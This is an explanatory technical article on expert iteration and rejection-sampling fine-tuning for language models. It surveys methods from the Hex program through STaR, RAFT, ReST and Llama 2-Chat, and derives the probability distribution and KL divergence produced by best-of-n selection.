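# Expert iteration: changing a language model's behaviour by selecting among its own responses

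## The loop and the ideas needed to follow it

Expert iteration is a method of training a language model on selected samples of its own output. A developer draws several responses from the model for each of many prompts, keeps those that a test or judge ranks highest, trains the model further on them, and repeats the procedure with the changed model. The name comes from research on board games. A single pass is called rejection-sampling fine-tuning, and some papers use the name RAFT (reward-ranked fine-tuning) for much the same loop. Developers have used expert iteration to shorten formal proofs, raise mathematics scores and tune chat assistants.

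### Responses as draws from a distribution

A language model takes text and computes a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. To produce a response, a program draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens in a response gives the probability of the response. The model therefore assigns a probability to every possible response, including gibberish. Researchers use the word *policy* for a model viewed as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The *base policy* is the model before the first pass of expert iteration.

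Whole responses have tiny probabilities. In *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE*, Patel (2025) calculates that a nine-word sentence has a probability of about 3 × 10⁻⁴¹ if each word is one token and all 32,000 tokens in the vocabulary are equally likely at every step. A trained model spreads its probability much less evenly, which is why its text is coherent. Still, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out, single tokens usually have a probability above zero, while whole sequences can be astronomically improbable. The model could already produce any response in principle, but a developer who draws four responses, or even four thousand, will never see most of the possibilities.

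*Temperature* is a setting that sharpens or flattens the distribution during sampling. Two tokens with probabilities of 80% and 20% at temperature 1 have about 94% and 6% at temperature 0.5, and 67% and 33% at temperature 2. Expert iteration needs some of this randomness, because it can't select a better response if all four candidates are identical. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives 0.7 to 1.0 as a common range.

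*Fine-tuning* means training a finished model a little more, on a smaller set of example responses. As in the original training, a program goes through each example token by token and adjusts the model's weights, the numbers inside the network, so that the token that comes next in the example gets a higher probability. A model fine-tuned on a thousand curt examples will give curt answers more often.

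A *reward* is the number used to rank candidates. It can be explicit, like a score out of ten, or implicit, as when a person picks the best answer.

*KL divergence* measures how far one probability distribution is from another. To compare a new policy with an old one, it averages the logarithm of the ratio of new to old probability over responses drawn from the new policy. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. If a policy gives a short answer 25% of the time and a long one 75% of the time, and training makes them equally likely, the divergence is 0.14 nats. If the policy doesn't change, the divergence is zero. The order of the policies matters, and swapping them in this example gives 0.13 nats.

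### The loop

1. Collect a set of prompts.
2. For each prompt, sample n responses from the current policy. These are the *candidates*.
3. Have a *selector* rank the candidates by reward. The selector can be a person, a reward model (a network that predicts how people would rate a response), another language model, or an automatic check such as a calculator.
4. Keep the top candidate for each prompt, or every candidate that passes, and discard the others. The kept prompts and responses form the selected set.
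5. Fine-tune the policy on the selected set.
6. Return to step 2 with the fine-tuned policy.

One pass through steps 2 to 5 is a *round*.

Suppose the question is how to boil an egg, n is four, and the sampled answers are 140, 95, 60 and 210 words long. The selector counts words and keeps the shortest answer, which has 60. The developer does the same for a thousand other questions and fine-tunes the model on the selected answers. The developer hasn't written any short answers or prompted the model for them, but the training text is shorter than the model's usual output, so short answers become more likely. In the next round, the four answers might be 90, 70, 45 and 120 words long, and the same selector would keep the 45-word one.

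Selecting by word count alone favours answers too short to be useful, such as "Boil it", so published versions of the experiment also test for correctness. *ProofOptimizer* (Gu, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) started from 145,000 machine-written proofs in Lean, a language whose compiler checks whether a proof is valid. In each round, the model produced four rewrites of every proof. The compiler rejected the invalid ones, and the shortest valid rewrite was selected if it was at least 20% shorter than the original. On miniF2F, a standard benchmark of formal mathematics, a single attempt shortened proofs by an average of 17.6% before the first round, and by 33.4%, 45.1% and 49.0% after rounds one, two and three.

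Their two changes to the plain loop probably helped. The shortened proofs became the starting material for the next round, and from the second round on, the selected set also paired the long originals with their latest short versions. The model therefore trained on larger reductions in length than it had made in any one sample.

Implementations also differ in whether the selector compares candidates within each prompt or across all prompts. Lambert gives an example with five prompts and four candidates each. Keeping the best candidate for each prompt selects one response per prompt, while keeping the five highest-reward candidates overall selects two from one prompt and none from another. If the selector favours brevity, pooling candidates across prompts would skew the selected set towards easy questions, because hard ones need longer answers. For this reason, Munkhbat, Ho and colleagues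 (2025), in *Self-Training Elicits Concise Reasoning in Large Language Models*, chose the shortest correct answer to each question.

Implementations also differ over which model to fine-tune in step 5. *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) contrasts RAFT, which continues from the current model, with an earlier method, STaR, which starts again from the original model each round. The number of rounds is hard to compare across papers because a round has no standard size. For Gu and colleagues, it was a pass over the whole collection of proofs, while Xiong and colleagues drew fresh candidates for every batch of 1,024 prompts.

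Every variant trains on *on-policy data*, which is text sampled from the current or a very recent version of the model being trained. Lambert notes that reinforcement-learning researchers traditionally use the term only for output from the exact current model, while people who tune models on preferences also use it for output from an earlier checkpoint. Expert iteration falls somewhere between the two usages because the model that generated the candidates is current when a round's fine-tuning begins and slightly out of date by the time it ends.

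### Neighbouring methods

Best-of-n sampling uses steps 2 and 3 of the loop but doesn't update the model's weights. A program samples n candidates and gives the user the one with the highest reward. Because the policy hasn't changed, the program has to sample n responses again for the next question. Munkhbat and colleagues give this repeated sampling as their reason for fine-tuning.

In the proof experiment, keeping the shortest valid result of 32 attempts per proof cut the length of miniF2F proofs by 56.2% before any expert iteration. After three rounds of training, a single attempt cut it by 49.0%. Most of the shortening that training achieved in one attempt was therefore already available by sampling the original model 32 times.

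Fine-tuning on text from people or another model is the same operation as step 5 and uses the same code, differing only in the source of the examples. Narayanan, Ponnapati and colleagues (2024), in *Aviary*, call it behaviour cloning and describe expert iteration as rounds of behaviour cloning on the model's own successful attempts.

Munkhbat and colleagues found that the source of the training solutions matters. They fine-tuned five small models to reason briefly, using concise solutions from different sources. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, training on human-written solutions cut the models' answers to 55% of their original length, but accuracy fell to 84% of its starting value. Training on the models' own shortest correct solutions, picked from 16 samples, cut length only to 87% and kept accuracy at 99%. The human solutions were much shorter, so this comparison is not quite fair.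 On MATH, a harder set, the resulting lengths were nearly equal. Solutions written by GPT-4o cut length to 87% and accuracy to 91% of their starting values, while the models' own solutions cut length to 90% and raised accuracy to 102%. The five models varied a good deal around these averages, but the results fit the researchers' explanation that text from a model's own distribution disturbs its other abilities less.

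Text from outside the model can supply successful examples when the model cannot produce any itself. Narayanan and colleagues wanted to run expert iteration on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in scientific tasks that required many steps with software tools. The model could not produce successful attempts, so the selector would have had nothing to keep. They used behaviour cloning to fill the first selected set, then continued with expert iteration.

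Reinforcement learning is the method most closely related to expert iteration, and some authors count expert iteration as a simple form of it. The usual distinction is how they treat bad samples. Expert iteration discards them, so a model that makes the same mistake in every rejected candidate gets no direct correction for it. Patel lists this weakness as not learning from mistakes. REINFORCE, one of the oldest reinforcement-learning algorithms, trains on all the samples and multiplies each one's contribution by its reward. A negative reward reverses the training step, which lowers the probability of that response.

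Rejected responses also lose probability under expert iteration, because probabilities must sum to one and the chosen responses gain some, but the loss is indiscriminate. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) analysed this token by token in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*. Rewarding a correct sample raises the probability of its tokens and lowers that of every alternative, including alternatives that would also have led to a right answer. Penalising a wrong sample lowers the probability of its tokens and redistributes it among the alternatives in proportion to what each already had. When they trained a model only by penalising its wrong answers, its accuracy rose.

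Xiong and colleagues found a smaller gap than they expected between methods that learn from both correct and wrong answers and methods that learn only from correct ones. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open mathematics model, whose average accuracy over three benchmarks began at 23.6%. RAFT, with four candidates per prompt and training only on correct ones, reached 52.3%. PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, reached 52.5%, and GRPO, the algorithm behind the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, reached 56.3%. A version of RAFT that corrects for stale samples and limits the size of each update reached 56.1%, also without using wrong answers. RAFT improved faster than GRPO at the start, but GRPO later overtook it. For this kind of task, at least, discarding wrong answers reduces accuracy less than the theory suggests.

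### The question about selection

The selector only chooses among the model's responses. After the first set of prompts, the model writes all of its own training data, except in cases like the Llama model that needed outside help to begin. A reader may reasonably ask how a model could learn anything from this.

The forum writer harsimony (2022) proposed in *Bootstrapping Language Models* that the quality of the filter limits improvement, which ends once the filter can no longer tell good responses from very good ones. The essayist gwern replied in the comments that the better question is where new information comes from. On gwern's account, sampling 20 answers to a question and training on the majority answer adds no new facts. It can strengthen a correct tendency the model already has, but this works only about once. Games are different because playing them out under fixed rules generates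 new information for as long as the computing budget lasts.

Neither view quite covers a proof checker. It adds no text, but it marks each candidate as valid or invalid, which the model could not reliably do itself. How much the model can learn from this depends on what it samples, because a selector can only keep responses that were drawn. A response with a one-in-a-million chance per draw has about a 0.4% chance of appearing anywhere among four candidates for each of a thousand prompts.

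*Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k sampled responses to a problem is correct. If training merely makes a model's occasional successes more frequent, pass@1 rises and pass@k for large k hardly changes. In the length results of Gu and colleagues, both single attempts and the best of 32 attempts improved. The best of 32 went from a 56.2% cut in length to a 72.3% cut, so the trained model was producing rewrites that 32 samples from the base policy had rarely included. This doesn't show whether 3,000 samples from the base policy would have included them.

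Their single-attempt gains also shrank, from 15.8 percentage points in the first round to 3.9 in the third. *OptProver* (2026), which applies expert iteration to theorem proving in optimisation, also reports one large gain followed by smaller ones. *Saturation* is the state in which further rounds bring little or no improvement. Two other outcomes are worse. In *over-optimisation*, the selector's reward keeps rising while the quality it was meant to measure falls, as when a word count ends up rewarding "Boil it". In *collapse*, the model's responses narrow to a few forms, strategies or topics.

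The selector can only choose among responses the model already produces, but a few rounds of selection can nearly triple how much a model shortens a proof in one attempt. What can selection change in a model, how fast, and where does the change stop?

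## The methods it is modelled on

*Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) introduced the name "expert iteration" for a way of training a program to play Hex. In this two-player board game, played on a grid of hexagons, each player tries to connect their own pair of opposite edges with an unbroken chain of stones. The program did not involve language, and its expert did much more than pick from a handful of samples.

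### An apprentice and a tree search

The program contained two players. The *apprentice* was a neural network that immediately gave a probability to every legal move in a position. The *expert* was a tree search, which was far slower because it tried out continuations before choosing a move.

Monte Carlo tree search chooses a move by playing thousands of simulated games from the current position. Each simulation begins with moves that the search has already examined, favouring those that have often led to wins or have seldom been tried. When it reaches a new position, it plays random moves to the end of the game and credits the result to every move along the path. This is a form of lookahead, because the value of a move depends on what happened after it. After 10,000 simulations, the program plays the move it explored most.

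The two players train each other in a loop:

1. The current apprentice plays games against itself, and the program collects positions from them.
2. The tree search analyses each position and records which moves it prefers.
3. A new network learns to predict those preferences and becomes the next apprentice.
4. The program builds the new apprentice into the tree search, which makes a stronger expert, and returns to step 1.

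The simplest training target for step 3 is the single move the search chose. Anthony and colleagues got better results by training on the share of simulations that went to each move. If the search spent 6,000 of its 10,000 simulations on one move and 3,500 on another, the network learned to give them probabilities of 60% and 35%. Networks trained in these two ways predicted the search's choice about equally well, with error rates of 47.0% and 47.7%. But the network trained on shares was about 50 points stronger on the Elo scale used to rate chess players, enough to win roughly 57% of games between the two. The shares contain information about moves that were almost as good as the chosen one. The language-model methods below mostly use the cruder kind of target, training the model to copy the selected responses with equal weight.

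In step 4, the search already scores each move by its share of wins so far, plus a bonus for moves it has seldom tried. The apprentice adds another bonus:

100 × (apprentice's probability for the move) ÷ (number of times the search has tried it + 1)

A move with a probability of 30% gets a bonus of 0.3 after 99 tries and 0.01 after 2,999. Since the share of wins runs from 0 to 1, the apprentice strongly affects which moves the search tries first but has very little effect on its final choice, so the search can correct the apprentice's mistakes.

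According to Anthony and colleagues, two factors control how fast the loop learns. One is the performance gap between the apprentice and the expert built from it, which sets an upper limit on what the next apprentice can gain. The other is how much of that gap the next apprentice closes by imitation. If search adds 200 Elo points to an apprentice and the next apprentice closes three quarters of the gap, the round adds 150 points.

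Their experiments give a rough value for each. They trained a network on 400,000 moves chosen by a plain tree search, and the network alone then won 87 of 162 games against that search, so imitation had made it about as strong as the search. When they built the network into the search, the guided search won 97% of its games against the plain one, which also indicates how far the new expert was ahead of its own apprentice. Consulting the network halved the speed of the search, but the extra computing time doesn't explain the result, since a plain search with twice as many simulations won only 56% of games against the original.

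The final program, which also had a network that estimated who was winning, used no knowledge of Hex beyond the rules. It won 75.3% of its games against MoHex 1.0 when both ran 10,000 iterations per move, and 59.3% when MoHex ran 100,000. Versions of MoHex had won every Computer Games Olympiad tournament in Hex since 2009. However, the researchers could not obtain a version newer than 1.0, and MoHex 2.0 was about 250 Elo points stronger than 1.0 on a slightly larger board. Winning 75.3% of games corresponds to a lead of about 190 points over 1.0, so the program may not have been the best Hex player of its time. It was apparently still improving when training stopped.

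DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, which another group developed independently, applied the same loop to Go with roughly 100,000 times as much computation during training.

### From tree search to best-of-n

A language model can easily replace the apprentice, but it is less obvious what should replace the tree search. In most work since 2020, the expert has been the same language model plus a selector.

This change removed lookahead, so the model doesn't try different continuations of a sentence, see how they turn out and go back to choose a better one. The equivalent in Hex would be for the apprentice to play eight games straight through and then study the best one. *Beyond Human Data* (Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues, 2023) acknowledges using ordinary sampling where the Hex program used tree search, and suggests bringing search back as future work.

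Sampling from a language model also gives worse coverage than the search did in Hex. A 9-by-9 Hex board has at most 81 legal moves, and the search tried each of them at least once before choosing one, so the apprentice could never keep a move from being tried. Eight samples from a language model don't guarantee that any particular response will be tried.

Sampling is very simple. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) includes best-of-n as an alternative to reinforcement learning, in which a reward model selects among summaries sampled at a temperature of 0.7 from a model that has had only supervised training. In *WebGPT* (2021), Nakano, Hilton and colleagues trained a version of GPT-3 to answer questions using a text-based web browser by imitating people, then used a reward model to choose among its answers. Human judges preferred the chosen answers to those of the human demonstrators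 56% of the time, and to the most upvoted answer on Reddit 69% of the time.

Nakano and colleagues called this selection step rejection sampling. The name has caused some confusion because later papers use it for selection followed by fine-tuning. WebGPT had an expert in the Hex paper's sense, but it did not train an apprentice on the expert's choices.

### Selectors that check the answer

Mathematics was a natural place to apply expert iteration, because a program can often check whether an answer is right. The scores in the rest of this section come from models several generations old, so they are useful mainly for comparing a method with its alternatives at the time.

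*Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning* (Polu, Han and colleagues, 2022) applied expert iteration, which it credits to the group behind AlphaGo Zero, to proofs in Lean, and still used search. The model wrote proofs one step at a time. At each point, the program took the most promising unfinished goal, sampled eight possible next steps and had Lean test them, for up to 512 goals per attempt. It chose goals using the same model's estimates of how long the rest of the proof would be. This was the first of these language-model versions, and the later ones did not use lookahead.

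After each round, they fine-tuned the original model on the steps of every proof found so far. They also used goals that a successful search had visited but never proved as negative examples for the length estimates. After eight rounds, more than 90% of the training data came from the models themselves. With eight attempts per problem, the final model proved 34.5% of the miniF2F test set, compared with 31.1% for the model that entered the loop and 29.2% for the previous best system. With 64 attempts, it reached 36.6%.

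*STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022), short for Self-Taught Reasoner, dropped the search. It needs questions with known answers but does not need a worked solution for each one. The model sees about ten worked examples and then writes its reasoning and an answer for each question, taking the most probable token at every step. If the answer is right, the reasoning goes into the training set. Each question has only one candidate, so the selector filters candidates without ranking them.

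Zelikman and colleagues gave the model a second try at each question it failed, with the correct answer in the prompt as a hint. If the new reasoning led to that answer, they removed the hint and trained the model on the reasoning as though it had produced it without help. They called this *rationalisation*. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, their 6-billion-parameter model scored 72.5%, compared with 68.8% without the hints and 60.0% for the same model fine-tuned to give answers directly. A fine-tuned GPT-3, about 30 times larger, scored 73.0%.

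Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, introduced rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT), which used many more candidates and a single round. They first trained a model on the human-written solutions to GSM8K, then drew 100 solutions per question from it and discarded those with a wrong answer or faulty arithmetic. With the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, about 53 solutions per question remained. Most were near-copies, so they kept one solution for each distinct list of equations, which left about five. They then went back to the pretrained model and fine-tuned it on the human and selected solutions together. Accuracy rose from 35.9% to 41.7%. It reached 49.3% when they added solutions sampled from several other models, but the model was then no longer learning only from its own output.

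Singh and colleagues combined these ideas in ReST-EM, which samples 32 solutions to each mathematics problem or 64 programs for each coding problem and checks them against known answers or unit tests. It keeps at most ten correct ones per problem so that easy problems don't dominate the training set. Each round of fine-tuning starts from the original model. The larger of the two Google PaLM 2 models they tested gained 6.34 percentage points on MATH.

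A selector that checks only the final answer will accept a bad argument if the answer is correct. STaR and ReST-EM differed on whether to use hints or more sampling, largely because of this problem. Zelikman and colleagues found that sampling at higher temperatures produced more of these bad arguments and made the trained model worse, so they preferred hints. Singh and colleagues preferred sampling because, in their early tests, hints produced more of them. The models differed greatly in size and ability, which may explain the disagreement, but neither paper settles it.

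ReST-EM also comes with a mathematical description that fits most of this family. Singh and colleagues treat each round as one pass of *expectation-maximisation*, a statistical procedure with two alternating steps. The first defines a target distribution q over responses y to a prompt x:

q(y | x) ∝ r(x, y) × p(y | x)

Here p is the current policy and r is the reward. If correct responses get a reward of 1 and the rest get 0, the target removes the wrong responses and scales up the correct ones in proportion. Suppose a model gives one correct solution 15% of the time, a second correct solution 5% of the time and wrong answers 80% of the time. The target gives the two correct solutions 75% and 25%. The second step adjusts the model's weights to minimise the KL divergence between the target and the policy, which is equivalent to ordinary fine-tuning on the samples that passed. In this view,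 STaR and RFT are variations in how to sample and how often to repeat, while the tree search in Hex uses more computation to get a better target.

### Selectors that score the answer

Most requests to a chat assistant have no answer key, so for *RAFT*, Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2023) trained a reward model on human preferences between pairs of responses. Each round uses 2,048 prompts and keeps the highest-scoring of 8, 16 or 32 responses to each prompt. The method uses only the order of the rewards, so their scale doesn't matter.

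With 32 candidates, RAFT raised the average reward of a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model from 0.772 to 2.294. Dong and colleagues compare this with 2.077 for PPO, but another of their PPO runs reached about 2.16 with somewhat less fluent text, so RAFT's advantage in reward was fairly small. To save memory, they also had to train PPO by adjusting only a small set of added weights, while RAFT updated the whole model. Human judges compared responses from RAFT and the higher-reward PPO run on 100 prompts. They preferred RAFT on 44 and PPO on 32, and judged the other 24 to be ties.

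The RAFT results also show the two factors from the Hex paper. More candidates produced a better expert, but the apprentice captured a smaller share of the improvement. With eight candidates at a temperature of 1.0, the starting model's best response had an average reward of 2.48. After training, a single response averaged 2.143, which closed about 80% of the original gap between the model's typical response and its best of eight. With 32 candidates, the starting model's best response averaged 3.43 and the trained model's single response averaged 2.294, which closed 57% of a much wider gap.

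In *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling*, Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues (2023) reused each batch of samples because generating text takes a lot of compute. ReST samples once (a "Grow" step) and then fine-tunes several times on the same batch (the "Improve" steps). The reward threshold rises with each Improve step, from 0.7 to 0.99 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the training set gets smaller and better. ReST keeps every sample and human-written example that scores above the threshold.

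Gulcehre and colleagues tested the method on machine translation. For German to English, the average reward, on a scale from 0 to 100, rose from 70.9 to 77.8 after one Grow step and to 83.1 after two. PPO reached 71.6 with about as much data as one Grow step, so its score should be compared with 77.8. As with RAFT, these results use the same kind of score that guided the selection, and the variants ranked differently in human evaluations.

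### Llama 2-Chat

Meta's *Llama 2* paper (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) gives the most detailed early account of the method in a widely used product. It describes five successive versions of the chat model, labelled RLHF-V1 to V5 after reinforcement learning from human feedback. Up to V4, however, the only training algorithm in the RLHF stage was rejection-sampling fine-tuning.

Meta began by fine-tuning the pretrained model on 27,540 examples of good responses. Human annotators then wrote prompts and marked which of two responses, from different versions of the model, they preferred. Meta collected more than a million of these comparisons in weekly batches and used them to train two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety. In each round, Meta used the best reward model available at the time to pick one of the current 70-billion-parameter chat model's answers to each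 prompt.

The selector also changed from round to round. A reward model learns from the chat model's responses, and it becomes unreliable when the chat model starts to write differently. Touvron and colleagues therefore collected new human comparisons of the latest version's responses before each round of tuning. The expert in Hex improved because a better apprentice guided its search, while the expert in Llama 2-Chat improved both because the candidates got better and because people kept retraining the selector.

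Training also changed which sampling temperature produced the best top-scoring answer. After some rounds, that temperature was between 1.2 and 1.3 with 10 to 100 candidates. A developer who fixes the temperature at the start may therefore get less out of later rounds.

Until V3, each version learned only from samples drawn from the version before it. Overall quality rose, but some abilities got worse. V3, for example, was worse than earlier versions at writing rhyming poems. Touvron and colleagues responded by adding the best samples from all earlier versions to the training set. They report that this fixed the problem and improved performance considerably, but give no figures.

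Only the largest Llama 2-Chat model went through this sampling process. The smaller models trained on its selected answers, so their data was not on-policy.

After V4, the team ran PPO on the model produced by rejection sampling. They describe the two algorithms as differing in breadth and depth. Rejection sampling draws many responses to each prompt from the policy as it stood at the start of the round. PPO draws one response per prompt but updates the policy after every small batch, so later samples reflect earlier updates. Repeating rejection sampling over several rounds makes the two algorithms less distinct. In human comparisons, the final 70-billion-parameter model beat a March 2023 version of ChatGPT on 36% of prompts and tied on 31.5%. That model had been trained with both algorithms, so the result doesn't measure the effect of rejection sampling alone.

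### The choices side by side

The table compares the methods that include training. "Restart" means each round fine-tunes the same starting model, and "continue" means each round fine-tunes the latest one.

| Method | Selector | What it keeps | n per prompt | Rounds | Restart or continue | Older data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hex, Anthony and colleagues | Tree search | Share of simulations for each move | 10,000 simulations per move | 3 in the batch version | Restart with a new network | Discard in the batch version, pool in the online version |
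| Lean proofs, Polu and colleagues | Lean | All proofs found, without duplicate steps | 1 search, or 8 for some problems | 8 | Restart | Pool |
| STaR, Zelikman and colleagues | Known answer | All correct | 1, plus 1 with a hint | Until gains stop (16 for addition) | Restart | Discard |
| RAFT, Dong and colleagues | Reward model | Top one | 8, 16 or 32 | About 10 to 18 | Continue | Discard |
| RFT, Yuan and colleagues | Known answer and arithmetic check | All correct with distinct equations | Up to 100 | 1 | Restart | Keep human solutions |
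| ReST, Gulcehre and colleagues | Reward model | All above a rising threshold | 16 million samples per round in total | 1 or 2 | Continue | Keep human examples, replace samples |
| ReST-EM, Singh and colleagues | Known answer or unit tests | Correct ones, up to 10 | 32 or 64 | 3 for mathematics, 2 for code | Restart | Discard |
| Llama 2-Chat, Touvron and colleagues | Reward model | Top one | Several (reward curves run to 100) | 5 versions, the last with PPO added | Restart | Discard up to V3, then pool |

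Keeping only the top response gives every prompt the same weight, but when all eight responses to a prompt are bad, the model still trains on the best of them. A threshold avoids this by dropping the prompt, but it requires rewards to be comparable across prompts. This is simple when the reward depends on whether the answer is correct, and much less certain when a reward model supplies it.

Singh and colleagues compared restarting from the original model each round with continuing from the latest one, using a PaLM 2 model trained on coding problems. The two approaches gave similar scores on new problems of the same kind, but restarting did substantially better on HumanEval, a different set of coding problems. This suggests that a model which continues from round to round overfits to the problems it trains on. This is only one comparison on one model, but Zelikman and colleagues also gave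 overfitting as their reason for restarting.

The evidence for pooling data is also reasonably consistent. In Hex, the online version, which reused moves from earlier rounds, clearly beat the version that started over with new data each time, partly because it could update the expert more often. Touvron and colleagues used pooling to recover lost abilities. Polu and colleagues pooled their proofs and had to remove duplicates across rounds to keep training stable. The drawback is that pooled data becomes less on-policy as it ages, and none of these papers measures that effect separately.

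### Use in 2025 and 2026

Developers still use rejection-sampling fine-tuning, often alongside reinforcement learning. It can come first, so that reinforcement learning starts with a model that already succeeds at some of its tasks. It can also come between two stages of reinforcement learning, with the best outputs of one stage used to fine-tune the model that starts the next. ByteDance's 2025 report on Seed1.5-VL, a model that works with images and text, describes four rounds of this. Llama 2-Chat's training had earlier combined the two methods in a similar way, applying PPO after rejection sampling and then sampling again from the resulting model.

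Researchers still use the older versions as tools and as points of comparison. *BrowserAgent* (2025) describes rejection-sampling fine-tuning as widely adopted and extends it to agents that operate a web browser. *EpiCaR* (2026) uses STaR, which Zelikman and colleagues introduced in 2022, as its main iterative baseline. It argues that training only for correct answers often makes a model's confidence a worse guide to its accuracy.

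As the methods have spread, researchers have come to use their names more loosely. *Teaching LLMs According to Their Aptitude* (2025) describes rejection fine-tuning as using a teacher model, such as GPT-4, to write the candidates. The filter is the same, but the model being trained learns from another model's solutions, which earlier results suggest can disturb its other abilities more. Some researchers also use "expert iteration" for agents whose weights stay frozen. Any improvement must then come from something outside the network, such as the prompt, and nothing corresponds to the apprentice in the Hex program.

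## Selection: what picking one of several does to the probabilities

In almost every method in the table above, a selector picks from several samples. The picked responses follow a new probability distribution, which that round of fine-tuning trains the model to copy. When the selector always takes the best candidate, the new distribution has an exact formula.

### The best-of-n distribution

Suppose a model can give only three responses to a prompt, A, B and C, with probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01. The selector ranks C highest, then B, then A. The model samples four responses, and the selector keeps the highest-ranked one.

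For any response y, let F(y) be the chance that a random sample is no better than y, and let G(y) be the chance that it is strictly worse. For B, F is 0.99, because both A and B count, and G is 0.90. The derivation takes three steps:

1. The best of n candidates is no better than y only if every candidate is no better than y. The samples are independent, so this happens with probability F(y)ⁿ.
2. The best candidate is strictly worse than y only if every candidate is strictly worse than y. This happens with probability G(y)ⁿ.
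3. Subtracting the second probability from the first leaves the cases in which the best candidate ranks level with y. If no two responses have the same reward, that candidate must be y itself.

The probability of y under best-of-n is therefore

F(y)ⁿ − G(y)ⁿ

With n = 4, the example works out as follows:

- A: 0.90⁴ − 0⁴ = 0.656
- B: 0.99⁴ − 0.90⁴ = 0.304
- C: 1⁴ − 0.99⁴ = 0.039

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, prove the formula in a way that is easy to picture with a one-metre ruler. The responses lie along the ruler from worst to best, each taking up a length equal to its probability. A covers the first 90 centimetres, B the next nine and C the last one. Sampling the model is like dropping a point on the ruler at random, and best-of-four takes the rightmost of four points. That point is much more likely than a single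 point to land near the right-hand end, but it still lands on A about two thirds of the time.

When several responses have the same reward, the formula gives their total probability. If the selector breaks ties at random, their probabilities relative to each other don't change.

Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024), in *BOND*, a paper on training a model to imitate its own best-of-n output, write the same distribution as a product. Their Theorem 1, with p(y) for the original probability, is

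p(y) × F(y)ⁿ⁻¹ × [1 + G(y)/F(y) + (G(y)/F(y))² + … + (G(y)/F(y))ⁿ⁻¹]

The formula comes from adding up the probabilities that y first appears at each of the n positions among the candidates. It agrees with the subtraction formula because aⁿ − bⁿ equals (a − b)(aⁿ⁻¹ + aⁿ⁻²b + … + bⁿ⁻¹), and when a is F(y) and b is G(y), a − b is p(y).

The product form is useful because it separates the original probability from what selection does to it. The factor F(y)ⁿ⁻¹ is a penalty that quickly becomes severe if many responses beat y. The bracket corrects for the chance of drawing the same response more than once, and it lies between 1 and n. For B, the penalty is 0.970 and the bracket is 3.487, so selection multiplies B's probability by 3.38. For A, the worst response, the bracket is exactly 1, so selection multiplies A's probability by the penalty alone, which is 0.729.

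### Ranks, and the limit of n

As in RAFT, only the order of the rewards matters. The selector can give A, B and C rewards of 1, 2 and 3 or of 1, 2 and 1,000 with the same result, so how much better C is than B has no effect.

When every single response is rare, as long answers are, the multiplier simplifies to almost exactly n × F(y)ⁿ⁻¹. It then depends only on n and on the response's percentile among the model's own answers to that prompt:

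| Percentile of the response | n = 2 | n = 4 | n = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | 0.20 | 0.004 | about 0 |
| 50th | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.0005 |
| 75th | 1.50 | 1.69 | 0.21 |
| 90th | 1.80 | 2.92 | 3.29 |
| 99th | 1.98 | 3.88 | 13.8 |
| Best possible | 2 | 4 | 16 |

Drawing more candidates mainly raises the probability of the very best responses. With four candidates, a response gains probability if it is above roughly the 63rd percentile. With 16, it has to be above about the 83rd. A response at the 75th percentile therefore gains probability under n = 4 but loses most of it under n = 16, while one at the 90th percentile gains by a similar factor in both cases.

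Sessa and colleagues show that best-of-n is also the exact solution to a standard reinforcement-learning problem, in which the reward is essentially the logarithm of the response's percentile and the penalty for moving away from the original model has a weight of 1/(n − 1). On a logarithmic scale, going from the 1st percentile to the 2nd is worth as much as going from the 50th to the 100th, so best-of-n does more to avoid bad responses than to find superb ones.

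Selection can multiply a response's probability by at most n, because the bracket never exceeds n and the penalty never exceeds 1. More simply, the selector can pick y only if y is among the candidates, which happens with probability at most n times p(y). C comes close to this limit, with a gain of 3.94, because it is both rare and top-ranked. A common response stays well below the limit even if it is top-ranked. For example, best-of-four raises a top-ranked response's probability from 0.5 to 0.94, which is less than double.

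The limit applies to kinds of response as well as to individual ones. If 1% of a model's answers to a question are under 50 words and the selector keeps the shortest of four, then 3.9% of the picked answers will be under 50 words. One round is therefore far from enough to make the model always brief.

If y has a probability of zero, F(y) equals G(y) and the new probability is also zero. If y is merely very improbable, selection can multiply its probability by at most n, so best-of-four turns a one-in-a-billion response into at most a four-in-a-billion one. If fine-tuning later makes such a response common, it must do so by generalising from other responses, since selection supplies no examples of it.

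### How far selection moves the policy

KL divergence, which averages the logarithm of the multiplier over the picked responses, puts a single number on the whole shift. When all responses are rare, the multiplier is n × F(y)ⁿ⁻¹, and its logarithm is log n + (n − 1) log F(y). The percentile of the picked response is the highest of n random points between 0 and 1, and the average logarithm of that highest point is −1/n. Putting these together gives

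KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 4 this is 1.386 − 0.75, or 0.64 nats. It grows slowly, reaching only 3.62 nats with 100 candidates.

From *Learning to summarize from human feedback* onwards, many papers quoted this expression as the exact divergence. Beirami and colleagues proved that it is only an upper bound. In the A/B/C example, the actual divergence is

0.656 × log 0.729 + 0.304 × log 3.38 + 0.039 × log 3.94 = 0.22 nats

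which is about a third of what the formula gives. The reason is repetition. In 66% of cases all four candidates are A, so the selector has nothing to choose between and the result is the same as if the model had drawn one sample.

The paper's example is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Selection can at most produce the better output every time, which is a divergence of log 2, or 0.69 nats, but the formula grows without limit as the number of candidates increases.

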